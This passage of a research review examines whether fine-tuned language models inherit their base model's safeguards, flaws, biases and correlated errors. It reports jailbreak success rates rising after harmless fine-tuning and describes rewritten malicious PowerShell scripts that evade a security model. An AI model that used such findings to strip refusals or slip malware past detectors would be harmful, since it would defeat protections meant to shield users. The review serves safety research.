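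Later studies have found the same effect, though its size varied widely. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a Llama model fine-tuned on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse*, the researchers did the safety training of a raw Llama 2 model themselves, so they knew exactly which examples it had learned from. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) covers guard models, which screen text for safety. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2026), Pandey, Simko and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for a Llama chat model on several subjects, then attacked the model with three automated jailbreak methods.

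| Study | Model | Harmless training data | Harmful requests that succeed, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeTune* | Llama 3.2 3B | Medical consultations | 13.0% | 42.5% |
| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* | Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 3.3% | 32.3% |
| *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* | Llama 2 7B | Summaries of chats | 3.3% | 29.7% |
| *When Safety Geometry Collapses* | Guard models | Alpaca | 9.2% | 17.1% |
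| Pandey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Alpaca | 18.8% | 20.4% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Engineering | 18.8% | 20.0% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Law | 18.8% | 21.7% |
| Pandey and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Cybersecurity | 18.8% | 21.7% |

The rows use different requests and different ways of judging success, so only the change within a row is meaningful. The change is in the same direction in every row, but Pandey and colleagues report small changes. Their published rates are consistent with a test of 80 prompts. If so, the largest increase for any single attack on a model trained on harmless data, 5 percentage points, amounts to four prompts. They also used small datasets for the three specialist subjects, with 476 to 1,131 examples each, and stopped training early.

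Broad catastrophic forgetting doesn't explain why the models lost some of their refusals, because they kept most of their abilities. The medical model's score on a medical exam fell only from 52.5% to 50.6%, and general knowledge scores in the study by Pandey and colleagues stayed within 0.2 points of the original for all four harmless datasets.

Refusals may be unusually fragile because of how safety training works. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer and depends on a small part of the weights. Other proposed causes are a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings and the shape of the loss function. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues instead that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that routes harmful requests to a refusal. If so,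 a model that has lost its refusals could still be easy to repair.

The evidence suggests that fine-tuning removes only part of the effect of safety training. The Llama 2 study included a comparison model with no safety training. Before fine-tuning on Alpaca, this model gave harmful answers 60 percentage points more often than the safety-trained model. Afterwards the gap was 23 points, so a little over a third of the effect remained.

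Blending the medical model's weights, layer by layer, with those of the original also restored about half of the refusals it had lost, raising the rate from 57.5% to 72.0% with little effect on its medical accuracy. This is only weak evidence that the refusals had survived fine-tuning, because blending puts some of the original weights back.

### Which data weaken refusals

The loss varies between products built on the same base, so it must depend on more than the base. Researchers have recently looked for properties of the data that predict how much a product loses.

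Fine-tuning may weaken a model's refusals more when its data resembles the examples that taught the base to refuse. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* compares models given safety training on the examples most similar to the later task with models trained on the least similar ones. With 5,000 safety examples, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 44.7% of requests after fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset when the safety examples were the most similar, and 39.7% when they were the least similar. The largest gap, 10.3 points, appeared in a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to summarise chats. But with 1,000 safety examples and Alpaca, a random selection led to more harmful answers than the most similar one (56.3% against 48.3%), which similarity doesn't explain. The effect of similarity looks real but not much larger than the noise.

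Narrow data can also do more damage than varied data. The same researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmless examples from a single cluster of similar questions. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 56.3%, compared with 40.7% after training on 100 examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful material. A specialised product may be trained on similarly repetitive data, although few companies would use so little of it.

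Pandey and colleagues correlated features of their datasets with attack success. Longer answers, more toxic language and less varied vocabulary in the answers were associated with weaker safeguards. But they had only six datasets, and the two that were deliberately harmful produced by far the highest attack success rates. The correlations may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data, which would make them of little use to a company choosing among harmless datasets.

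The behavior a model is trained to perform may matter more than the topic of the training data. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) finds that training on ordinary harmless data reduces safety comparatively little, and that the loss is greater when training teaches a model to answer questions it would at first have refused. Even so, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in a small Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B.

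Developers can limit the damage by adding safety examples to their own data. In the Llama 2 study, adding 3% safety examples cut the rate of harmful answers after the chat-summary training from 29.7% to 2.7%. After training on Alpaca, the rate fell less, from 32.3% to 21.7%. Two products with the same base and the same business data could therefore have quite different failure rates if only one developer added safety examples.

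### New flaws in a security model

Adaptation can also add weaknesses. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a model specialised for computer security, with Meta's chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Each model judged whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for automating computer tasks, were malicious. On a small set of ordinary scripts, the security model was right every time and Llama was right 95.3% of the time. The security model did better because it raised fewer false alarms.

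Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts to look different but do the same thing. The security model missed 6 of 44 rewritten scripts in the first set, 4 of 46 in the second and 9 of 63 in the third. Llama missed none of the 153. All the security model's misses came from a few kinds of rewriting. With several of these, it missed every script, but the samples had only four scripts each. Fetterman therefore treats these kinds of rewriting as targets for further testing and doesn't estimate how often they would evade detection in practice.

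To find the cause, Fetterman switched off parts of the models and copied internal signals from one script to another. Both models used the same early component and the same middle layer to collect evidence that a script was malicious, a mechanism the security model had apparently inherited. In the missed scripts that Fetterman examined, the evidence was still present, but other calculations in the network reversed its effect on the verdict. The specialised training seems to have tied the verdict to particular words that usually mark an attack, which helps on ordinary scripts but causes mistakes on disguised ones.

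The weakness persisted under new instructions. When Fetterman told the security model to judge each script by its overall purpose, it stopped missing one group of scripts but started missing others. On 43 of the rewritten scripts, misses rose from 5 to 12.

Fetterman calls Llama's chat model the base of the security model, but according to the paper, the security model was built from the raw Llama 3.1 8B, through further pretraining on security texts and then its own instruction tuning. Meta's chat model is a separate adaptation of the same raw model. The security model's training may have introduced the weakness, or the raw model may already have had it and Meta's chat training removed it. Testing the raw model on the same scripts would help to show which happened. Either way, two models from the same pretrained base ended up with different failures.

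### Whether the products still fail together

The loss of refusals shows that a base model's safeguards don't reliably persist in its derivatives. But the derivatives may all lose the same refusals, so they don't necessarily fail independently.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning tends to weaken safeguards. Every harmless dataset in the table had this effect, and in *When Safety Geometry Collapses* attack success rose on all four benchmarks, by 3.2 to 13.0 points. Medical models are a partial exception. According to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made UltraMedical consistently safer but made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. Results may also vary between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that estimating a fine-tuned model's safety robustly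 requires several rounds of fine-tuning and evaluation.

But average rates can't show whether two products fail on the same requests. The medical model from SafeTune failed to refuse 13.0% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 42.5% afterwards. If a second company built another medical assistant on the same base with the same result, and both products kept all of the base's original failures, each would have new failures on 29.5% of requests. Those new failures could overlap completely, partly or not at all.

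| Overlap between the two products' new failures | Both products fail | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | −0.21 |
| As much as chance would produce | 23.0% | 0.20 |
| Complete | 42.5% | 1.00 |

The middle row follows from a simple formula. If the base fails on a share b of requests, and each product independently adds failures on a share a of the rest, then

P(both fail) = b + (1 − b)a².

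Here b is 0.13 and a is 0.295/0.87, or about 0.34. The joint failure rate cannot fall below b, however different the new failures are. Even with a correlation of only 0.20, the two products together let through 23% of harmful requests, compared with 13% for the original model alone. A pair of derivatives can do better than their base only if at least one of them fixes some of the base's failures.

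New flaws therefore reduce correlation only when they differ between products, and even then they don't make the products safer. Fetterman's two models failed differently, so anyone who ran both and acted on either one's warning would have caught all 153 rewritten scripts. But Llama wasn't specialised for security, and a second vendor that trained on similar malware might teach its model to rely on the same telltale words. To find out, a tester would have to fine-tune the same base on several companies' data and compare the resulting models script by script.

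## The view that a shared base is not the main cause

In both the argument for persistence and the argument for overwriting, the base model is the source of shared failures. Other researchers doubt that it is the main source. Models with different bases still share much of their training data and methods, and they often reach similar accuracy. These similarities may be enough to make them fail in similar ways.

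Researchers can test this view by comparing the errors of models with no known common ancestor. If a shared base is the main cause of shared errors, these models should have few errors in common beyond chance, and models from one family should have many more.

### Wrong answers in common

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, on a Hugging Face leaderboard. They also used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

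When both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average on Helm, compared with 33% for random choice. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than random choice would predict.

Unlike error correlation, this measure ignores how often both models fail. Two models could rarely fail together and still give the same wrong answer whenever they do. The measure matters most to someone who treats agreement between two products as a sign that both are right. In an exploratory check, Ding (2026, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*) also found that GPT and Claude models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict, though only for the two smaller of three Claude models.

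Two Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors. Kim and colleagues say this is because one of them, which also handles images, was built on the related text model. But Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 agreed on 99.87%, and the researchers know of no publicly stated link between them. If some apparently unrelated models have an undisclosed connection, the average agreement between truly unrelated models is lower than the measured average.

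### How much a shared architecture adds

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each shared feature adds to a pair's agreement. The last row of the table combines three of their coefficients, one for each model's accuracy and one for the two accuracies multiplied together.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement from random choice | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Estimate for two average models from different developers | 39.8% | 60.2% |
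| Added by the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by the same architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

The Hugging Face estimate of 39.8% is for models that also have different architectures. It is 27 points above the rate expected from random choice, a gap more than three times what a shared architecture adds. If both models are two standard deviations above average in accuracy, the regression estimate rises by 14.5 points, nearly twice the effect of a shared architecture. A company that switches between two leading models may therefore gain less than one that switches between two mediocre ones.

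But the architecture figure does not measure the effect of a shared base, because Kim and colleagues took the architecture from a label that names the program code a model runs on. The Llama label covers Meta's models of every size, as well as Falcon3 and a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which have their own bases. The figure therefore mixes pairs of models that share a base with pairs that share only a label, which probably makes a shared base look less important than it is. Models derived from one base also tend to be the same size, and the regression counts similarity in size separately, so it splits the effect of a shared base across several coefficients.

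A hiring simulation in the same study better shows how much using different models can help. Twenty language models from five companies scored 60 CVs against job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms all used one model for the same job, they would all reject the same 75% of applicants. If each firm ranked applicants independently at random, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used different models, around 20% got none. Using different models therefore removed most of the shared rejections but left far more than independent random rankings would. Some of the remaining rejections may be correct, since some applicants don't suit the job.

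### Difficulty and the choice of null model

Unrelated models can fail together simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two teams build models that have nothing in common. Each model gets 10% of easy questions and 70% of hard questions wrong, and half of the questions are hard. Among the easy questions, the two models' errors are independent, and the same is true among the hard ones. Each model fails on 40% of all questions, and both fail on

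½ × 0.10² + ½ × 0.70² = 25%,

compared with 0.40² = 16% if errors were independent overall. The error correlation is (0.25 − 0.16)/(0.40 × 0.60), or about 0.38. An analyst who knew only the models' overall accuracy would conclude that they share a weakness. One who first separated easy from hard questions would find no correlation left to explain.

The same problem affects agreement on particular wrong answers. Kim and colleagues compared the rate of agreement with the rate expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options, but one wrong option is often more plausible than the rest. They acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct, which would lead models with higher accuracy to choose them.

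Unpredictable events can similarly make forecasting errors correlate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events with known outcomes. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Errors correlated at 0.77 on average, even though three companies developed the models separately. But two forecasters who said 50% every time would have a correlation of 1, because the outcome would determine both errors. Much of the 0.77 could therefore reflect how hard the events were to predict. The CV ratings in the hiring study have a similar problem, because Kim and colleagues measured both models' errors against the same human score.

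Spiro's other results are harder to attribute to unpredictable events. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. On questions that closed before ChatGPT's launch, the average errors of human forecasters and models varied similarly across five topics (a correlation of 0.87). This would make sense if models learn human biases from shared text. But five topics are very few, and the similarity disappeared on later questions.

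A *null model* describes the errors an analyst would expect from models that are independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that an estimate of excess agreement depends on the choice of null model. They reanalysed data from Helm and Hugging Face with a method from psychological testing, in which the chance that model j answers item i correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(a_i θ_j + d_i).

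Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. When Jo and colleagues made d_i the same for every item, most pairs of models still had clearly correlated errors. When they let d_i vary, most of that correlation disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

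This doesn't prove that the models are independent, because a flexible enough null model can explain any shared failure. For two models, an analyst could sort questions into four types by whether both models fail, only the first fails, only the second fails, or neither fails. Failures would then be uncorrelated within each type, but only because the types are defined by the failures themselves. Jo and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of models.

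The choice of models also matters, because analysts estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model in the sample lacks the same fact, a question about it looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, they found almost no excess correlation. As they added other developers' models, the OpenAI models began to look related. *Random forests*, which are classifiers built from many decision trees, also looked independent until the sample included other kinds of classifier.

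An analyst who studied only ten derivatives of one base would mistake questions that the base handles badly for questions that are hard for all models. The analyst would need to include models from other bases to tell the two apart.

Jo and colleagues found two clusters of models on Hugging Face that neither overall accuracy nor subject specialisation explained well. The clusters seemed to follow the models' origins, such as their family, contributor or development process. This is evidence that lineage matters, but it doesn't separate the effect of a shared base from that of shared later training. For Helm, the researchers could not tell whether the models were independent or the sample was too uniform to show any dependence.

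The joint failure rate is the same whatever the cause. In the example with easy and hard questions, a hospital that consults both models gets two wrong answers 25% of the time. The cause does affect the remedy, because a different base may help if the two products have the same gap in their training, but not if the questions are hard for every model.

### Near-duplicates and answer letters

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) tested what patterns remain in models' errors after allowing for the models' skill and the questions' difficulty. Twenty-four models from ten families answered 500 multiple-choice questions, and Ali looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together.

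The largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters. Llama-3.2-1B answered A 81% of the time, so it scored well when the correct answer was A and below chance when the correct answer was any other letter. When Ali reordered the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. The pattern depended heavily on this one small model.

To reduce the effect of letter preferences, Ali then counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements. This left a weak pattern, with p-values of 0.026 and 0.041 under two versions of the null model. The sample included four groups of closely related models, each made up of successive releases or fine-tuned versions of the same size from one family. When Ali kept only one model from each group, the pattern was no longer significant, whichever model was kept. Ali also removed the same number of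 other models at random 24 times, and the pattern stayed significant each time.

Of all 276 pairs, the two with the most strongly correlated errors after the adjustment for skill and difficulty were Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and Llama-3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B. The models in each pair are closely related, as derivatives of one base would be, so this is some of the better evidence that lineage causes shared failures. But the evidence is fragile, because Ali identified the two pairs only after seeing the data, and removing Llama-3.2-1B alone also made the pattern non-significant. The study did not test whether the pairs fail together because of common training data or for some other reason.

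### Predicting shared errors from a model's writing

Developers rarely disclose enough about training to show how similarly two commercial models were made. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to infer this from the models' writing. They collected about 190,000 answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well two models' answers compressed together. If C(x) is the compressed length of answer x, and C(xy) is the compressed length of x and y joined, the distance between them is

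(C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}.

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 600 bytes together, they have many patterns in common and the distance is 0.4. If they compress to 850 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. Two answers can also look similar because they use the same characters in similar proportions, so Tieman and Markou scrambled each answer and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled text predicted.

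They then tested whether the corrected distance predicted shared wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. To allow for tempting wrong options, they estimated how prone the other 36 models were to the same mistake on each question. They also controlled for accuracy and for how similar the open-ended answers were in meaning.

Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the relationship was weak. The average rank correlation was −0.216, and the uncertainty interval excluded zero on only four benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 for those that wrote least alike. The result depends on the scrambling correction. Without it, pairs that wrote less alike shared slightly more wrong answers.

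This study suggests that some pairs of models are more independent than others, and that a buyer could estimate how independent a pair is without seeing the weights. But it can't show how much the base matters. Tieman and Markou note that their measure may pick up regularities from the weights, later training, prompts or how a model selects its words.

### Preference optimization and repeated runs

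Common training methods could also make errors more alike. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's chat models built on Llama, before and after preference optimization. They ran each version several times on two-choice questions about common misconceptions. After preference optimization, the error correlation between runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the 70-billion-parameter model. In a second pair of 8-billion-parameter models, it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the starting model was right only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

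These figures compare a model with itself, so they don't show that different models became more alike. Let q(x) be the probability that the model gets question x wrong on one run, and q̄ the average of q over all questions. If the runs are independent for any given question, their error correlation is

ρ = Var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄)).

Suppose a model gets half of the questions wrong 87.5% of the time and the other half wrong 12.5% of the time. The errors in two of its runs correlate at 0.56. If training changes those rates to 95% and 5%, the correlation rises to 0.81. The model's overall accuracy and its most likely answer to each question stay the same, but it gives those answers more consistently.

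Begin and colleagues also compared four chat models from different families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Errors correlated at 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between models. The lower figure partly reflects randomness within each model. For models A and B, the formula becomes

ρ_AB = r √(ρ_A ρ_B),

where ρ_A and ρ_B are the correlations between runs of each model, and r is the correlation between the two models' error probabilities. Applied to the averages, this gives an r of about 0.6. So the four families have different weaknesses, but they are far from independent.

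The formula also shows how preference optimization could make different models fail together more often. If r stayed at 0.6 and the correlation between each model's own runs rose from 0.56 to 0.80, the correlation between models would rise from about 0.34 to 0.48, even if their underlying weaknesses became no more alike. This is a prediction, because Begin and colleagues did not compare different models before and after preference optimization.

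Their results do give a rough idea of how much using a second model family helps. Suppose each model fails on 30% of questions. At a correlation of 0.68, two models both fail on about 23%. At 0.40, they both fail on about 17%, compared with 9% if they were independent. Changing families therefore provides less than half of the improvement that full independence would.

These numbers come from a workshop paper that used only 50 questions per trial and three trials for each correlation. The questions target misconceptions that many models pick up from human writing, so the models may look more alike than they would on other tasks. Products that different companies have fine-tuned may also be less correlated than repeated runs of one model. If so, switching to another base would help less.

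### The missing comparison

None of these studies measures error correlation between models that developers fine-tuned from one base on different data. The CLIP experiments by Bommasani and colleagues came close, but their image classifiers learned different tasks from the same photographs. The correlation between two companies' versions of one chat model could be near 0.68 (as for repeated runs), near 0.40 (as for different model families), or outside that range.

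In a direct test, researchers would fine-tune at least two base models separately on each of the same company datasets, with several training runs for each combination, and give every resulting model the same inputs. Comparing models with the same base but different data would show how much correlation remains after separate fine-tuning. Comparing models with different bases but the same data would show how much the fine-tuning data contribute, and the repeated runs would show how much is due to chance. The researchers would also need answers from a wider range of models to estimate how difficult each question is.

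Researchers may be able to make a first estimate with less work by using existing data. The Hugging Face leaderboard already holds the answers of many derivatives, and researchers could match these models to family trees like those that Laufer and colleagues mapped. They could then group the models by their actual base instead of by a broad architecture label. This would not fully separate the effect of the base from that of later training, because developers who choose the same base may also choose similar data.

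## Do biases and other dispositions survive fine-tuning?

Before chatbots became common, researchers tested whether fine-tuned models keep the social biases of their base model. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) used the name *bias transfer hypothesis* for the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining carry over into the tasks developers later fine-tune it for, and cause harm there. If the hypothesis is true, the maker of a base model could reduce bias in many products by correcting the base once; otherwise, each company has to look for bias in its own training data.

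### Text classifiers

An early test gave the hypothesis some support. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) studied RoBERTa on several tasks, including hate speech detection, where classifiers often flag harmless sentences such as "I am a Muslim" because they mention a social group. They trained RoBERTa on one hate speech dataset with a penalty for relying on words that name social groups. They then replaced the final classification layer and fine-tuned the model on a second dataset without the penalty.

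The table shows how unequally the resulting classifiers treated social groups. The score is the sum of the gaps between each group's false-positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better. Gab is a social network, and Stormfront is a white supremacist forum.

| Training | Bias after fine-tuning on Gab posts | Bias after fine-tuning on Stormfront posts |
|---|---|---|
| Final fine-tuning only | 20.0 | 11.5 |
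| First trained on the other dataset, no penalty | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| First trained on the other dataset, with the penalty | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final fine-tuning only, with the penalty | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Correcting the base model helped, but most of the improvement came from the extra round of hate speech training, even without the penalty. The penalty's contribution was smaller than the variation between runs. Its effect was clearer when Jin and colleagues split the Gab dataset in half and used one half for each stage. The score was 10.0 with the penalty in the first stage and 17.7 without it.

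The approach failed when the task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. A model that first learned to predict occupations, with a correction for gender bias, ended up more biased on pronouns than one that skipped that stage (9.3 against 8.0 on a different measure). A model that learned to predict occupations without the correction scored 10.5.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the correction lasted, in the cases where it did, because the penalty reduced both the influence of group words on the classifier's output and the gradient of that influence with respect to the weights. Later training steps would therefore change the influence little at first, which fits the first-order argument for persistence.

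Steed and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from online biographies and, separately, to flag toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. Before fine-tuning, they altered the base model by applying a standard bias correction to its word representations, adding random noise, or replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones.

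None of these changes had much effect on bias in occupation prediction. Even after the correction, the classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often from biographies that used "he" as from those that used "she". A classifier with random starting weights had nearly the same pattern of bias across 28 occupations as the pretrained one (correlation 0.93). Random weights contain no stereotypes, so it must have learned the bias from the biographies alone. In the toxicity task, the correlation was 0.64. Without pretraining, the typical bias fell modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not.

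Steed and colleagues then used a regression to compare the two possible sources of bias:

log B_y = β₀ + β₁U_y + β₂π_y + controls.

For occupation y, B_y is the rate of correct predictions for "she" biographies divided by the rate for "he" biographies. U_y measures how strongly the base model associates the occupation with "she", and π_y is the share of "she" biographies in the fine-tuning data. The coefficient on π_y (β₂) was larger than the coefficient on U_y (β₁), the opposite of what we would expect if the base model were the main source of bias. Raising the share of "she" biographies by 10% was associated with a 6.5% rise in B_y. Lowering U_y by 0.3, about as much as the correction achieved for nurses, was associated with a 0.5% change.

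When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of "he" and "she" biographies within each occupation in the fine-tuning data, the pattern of bias barely changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original). If the fine-tuning data caused the bias, balancing it should have reduced the bias, although they point out that resampling changes how often a word appears but not the sentences around it.

In the toxicity task, Steed and colleagues went further and removed all mentions of identity terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data. A classifier with random starting weights then lost its original pattern of bias (a correlation of 0.09), but the pretrained classifier kept it (0.93). They suspect that RoBERTa had learned from its pretraining text that people often use "gay" as an insult. If so, the base model's bias persisted because the fine-tuning data no longer contained anything to replace it.

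### Image classifiers

Salman, Jain and colleagues make a version of the first-order argument for a linear classifier in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). The gradient on a training example is a multiple of that example, so training never changes the weights in directions perpendicular to all the examples.

When there are fewer fine-tuning examples than input values, the examples always leave some directions in the input space untouched. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so 1,000 training images leave at least 149,528 directions untouched. If the base model relies on a pattern in one of those directions, the fine-tuned classifier will too. This argument holds exactly for a linear model but is only suggestive for a deep network.

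Salman and colleagues therefore also tested deep networks. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and pretrained a classifier on the result. Then they fine-tuned it on several other image datasets that did not contain the square. Adding the square still caused mistakes on test images that the model otherwise classified correctly. The effect was weaker when they retrained every layer than when they retrained only the last one. The amount of bias that transferred did not clearly depend on how often the square had appeared in pretraining.

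More natural biases also survived fine-tuning. In one experiment, dogs always appeared with people in the pretraining images and cats never did. After fine-tuning on images without people, the model was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture. Ordinary ImageNet models also associate yellow circles with tennis balls. They remained sensitive to yellow circles after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with no tennis ball category, while models trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch were not.

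Fine-tuning data that contradicted the bias had more effect. When Salman and colleagues spread the yellow square evenly across all the categories in the fine-tuning data, training every layer removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, measured how much the fine-tuning data have to change to overwrite a base model's bias. They built a biased base model on purpose by training a network to tell men from women in celebrity photographs. They then fine-tuned it to detect 11 other attributes, using 1,024 images for each, and compared it with three less biased base models. The biased base model led to more biased classifiers for only four of the 11 attributes: earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

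A classifier was more likely to inherit the bias when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender, when gender was easier to see than the attribute, or when there were few training images. The choice of base model stopped affecting the bias at around 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Small changes to the fine-tuning data were often enough to reduce bias. In one test by Wang and Russakovsky, women made up 20% of the people with eye bags in the fine-tuning images, and the classifier's false-positive rates for men and women differed by 46 percentage points. Raising the share of women to 30% cut the gap to 27 points without changing accuracy (0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing). At 40%, the gap was 5 points and accuracy fell slightly, to 0.85. Changing the weight given to existing images, without collecting new ones, also helped, but less.

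The result was similar for objects that the pretraining data underrepresent. A model pretrained on ImageNet, whose photographs come mostly from richer countries, recognised 8.4% of household objects in a more geographically diverse collection. A model with more diverse pretraining recognised 13.1%. Both were fine-tuned on 128 images, 10% of them from the diverse collection. Doubling that share to 20%, or about 13 more images, raised the ImageNet model's accuracy to 21.7%, a larger gain than the more diverse pretraining gave.

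Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to the layers the earlier study kept frozen. But the two studies' results agree quite well when every layer is trained. In both, a bias could persist when the fine-tuning data did not address it, and it faded when enough examples contradicted it.

### Two bases and two instruction datasets

These classifiers choose from a fixed list of labels, while many current products write free-form answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested instruction-following models for *cognitive biases*, which are systematic departures from rational choice like those people show. One example is anchoring. If a model is asked whether it would allocate more than 74% of a budget to some purpose, and then how much, the first question may pull its second answer towards 74%.

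Each bias score compares a model's average answer to a prompt containing such a nudge with its answer to a neutral version. Scores run from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the model shows the expected human bias and a negative score means it leans the other way.

The researchers trained LoRA adapters for two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three random seeds per combination. Tulu-2 consists of conversations, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. They then measured 32 biases in each of the 12 resulting models.

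Itzhak and colleagues chose these base models because the developers' fine-tuned versions showed opposite tendencies on some biases. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true instead of by its logic.

| Bias | OLMo, raw | OLMo, fine-tuned on Tulu-2 | T5, raw | T5, fine-tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
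| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |

When the researchers swapped the datasets, most OLMo models still had negative scores on these two biases and most T5 models still had positive ones. The base therefore seems to have determined the direction of biases that were weak or absent in the raw model. Itzhak and colleagues call these *latent* biases that fine-tuning brings out. A tester who compared one derivative with its raw base might blame the fine-tuning data for the bias, and would need to compare it with other derivatives to see the base's influence.

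To compare all 32 biases at once, the researchers treated each model's scores as a list of coordinates and asked which models lay close together. They used the *silhouette score*, which for a single model is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to models in its own group and b is its average distance to models in the other group. The average is close to 1 for compact, well-separated groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

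| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Mean distance within groups | Mean distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random assignment | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping models by base gave a higher score than grouping them by instruction data, and only the base score was statistically significant. But both scores were low, and models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases. When Itzhak and colleagues used a separate score for each of the 200 scenarios per bias, the scores for the two groupings were closer (0.066 for the base and 0.034 for the instruction data), and both were significant. The base had more influence than the instruction data, but neither explained most of the differences between models.

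Some of those differences came from chance. Bias scores varied slightly more between random seeds than scores on a general knowledge test did. Even when averaged over three seeds, the new models' bias scores correlated with those of the developers' own fine-tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Each pair had the same base model and the same source of instruction data, although the new models used LoRA and, for T5, a much smaller sample of Flan. A company that tests a fine-tuned model for bias may therefore get a somewhat different result if it repeats the training.

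Other developers had fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The resulting models also grouped more by base model than by fine-tuning data. These developers had trained all the weights, so the pattern does not depend on LoRA.

Still, the two experiments cover only four bases. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and pretraining data, so we can't tell from the first experiment which of these causes the effect. Bias scores are averages, so they don't measure how correlated the derivatives' errors are.

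### Why the studies disagree

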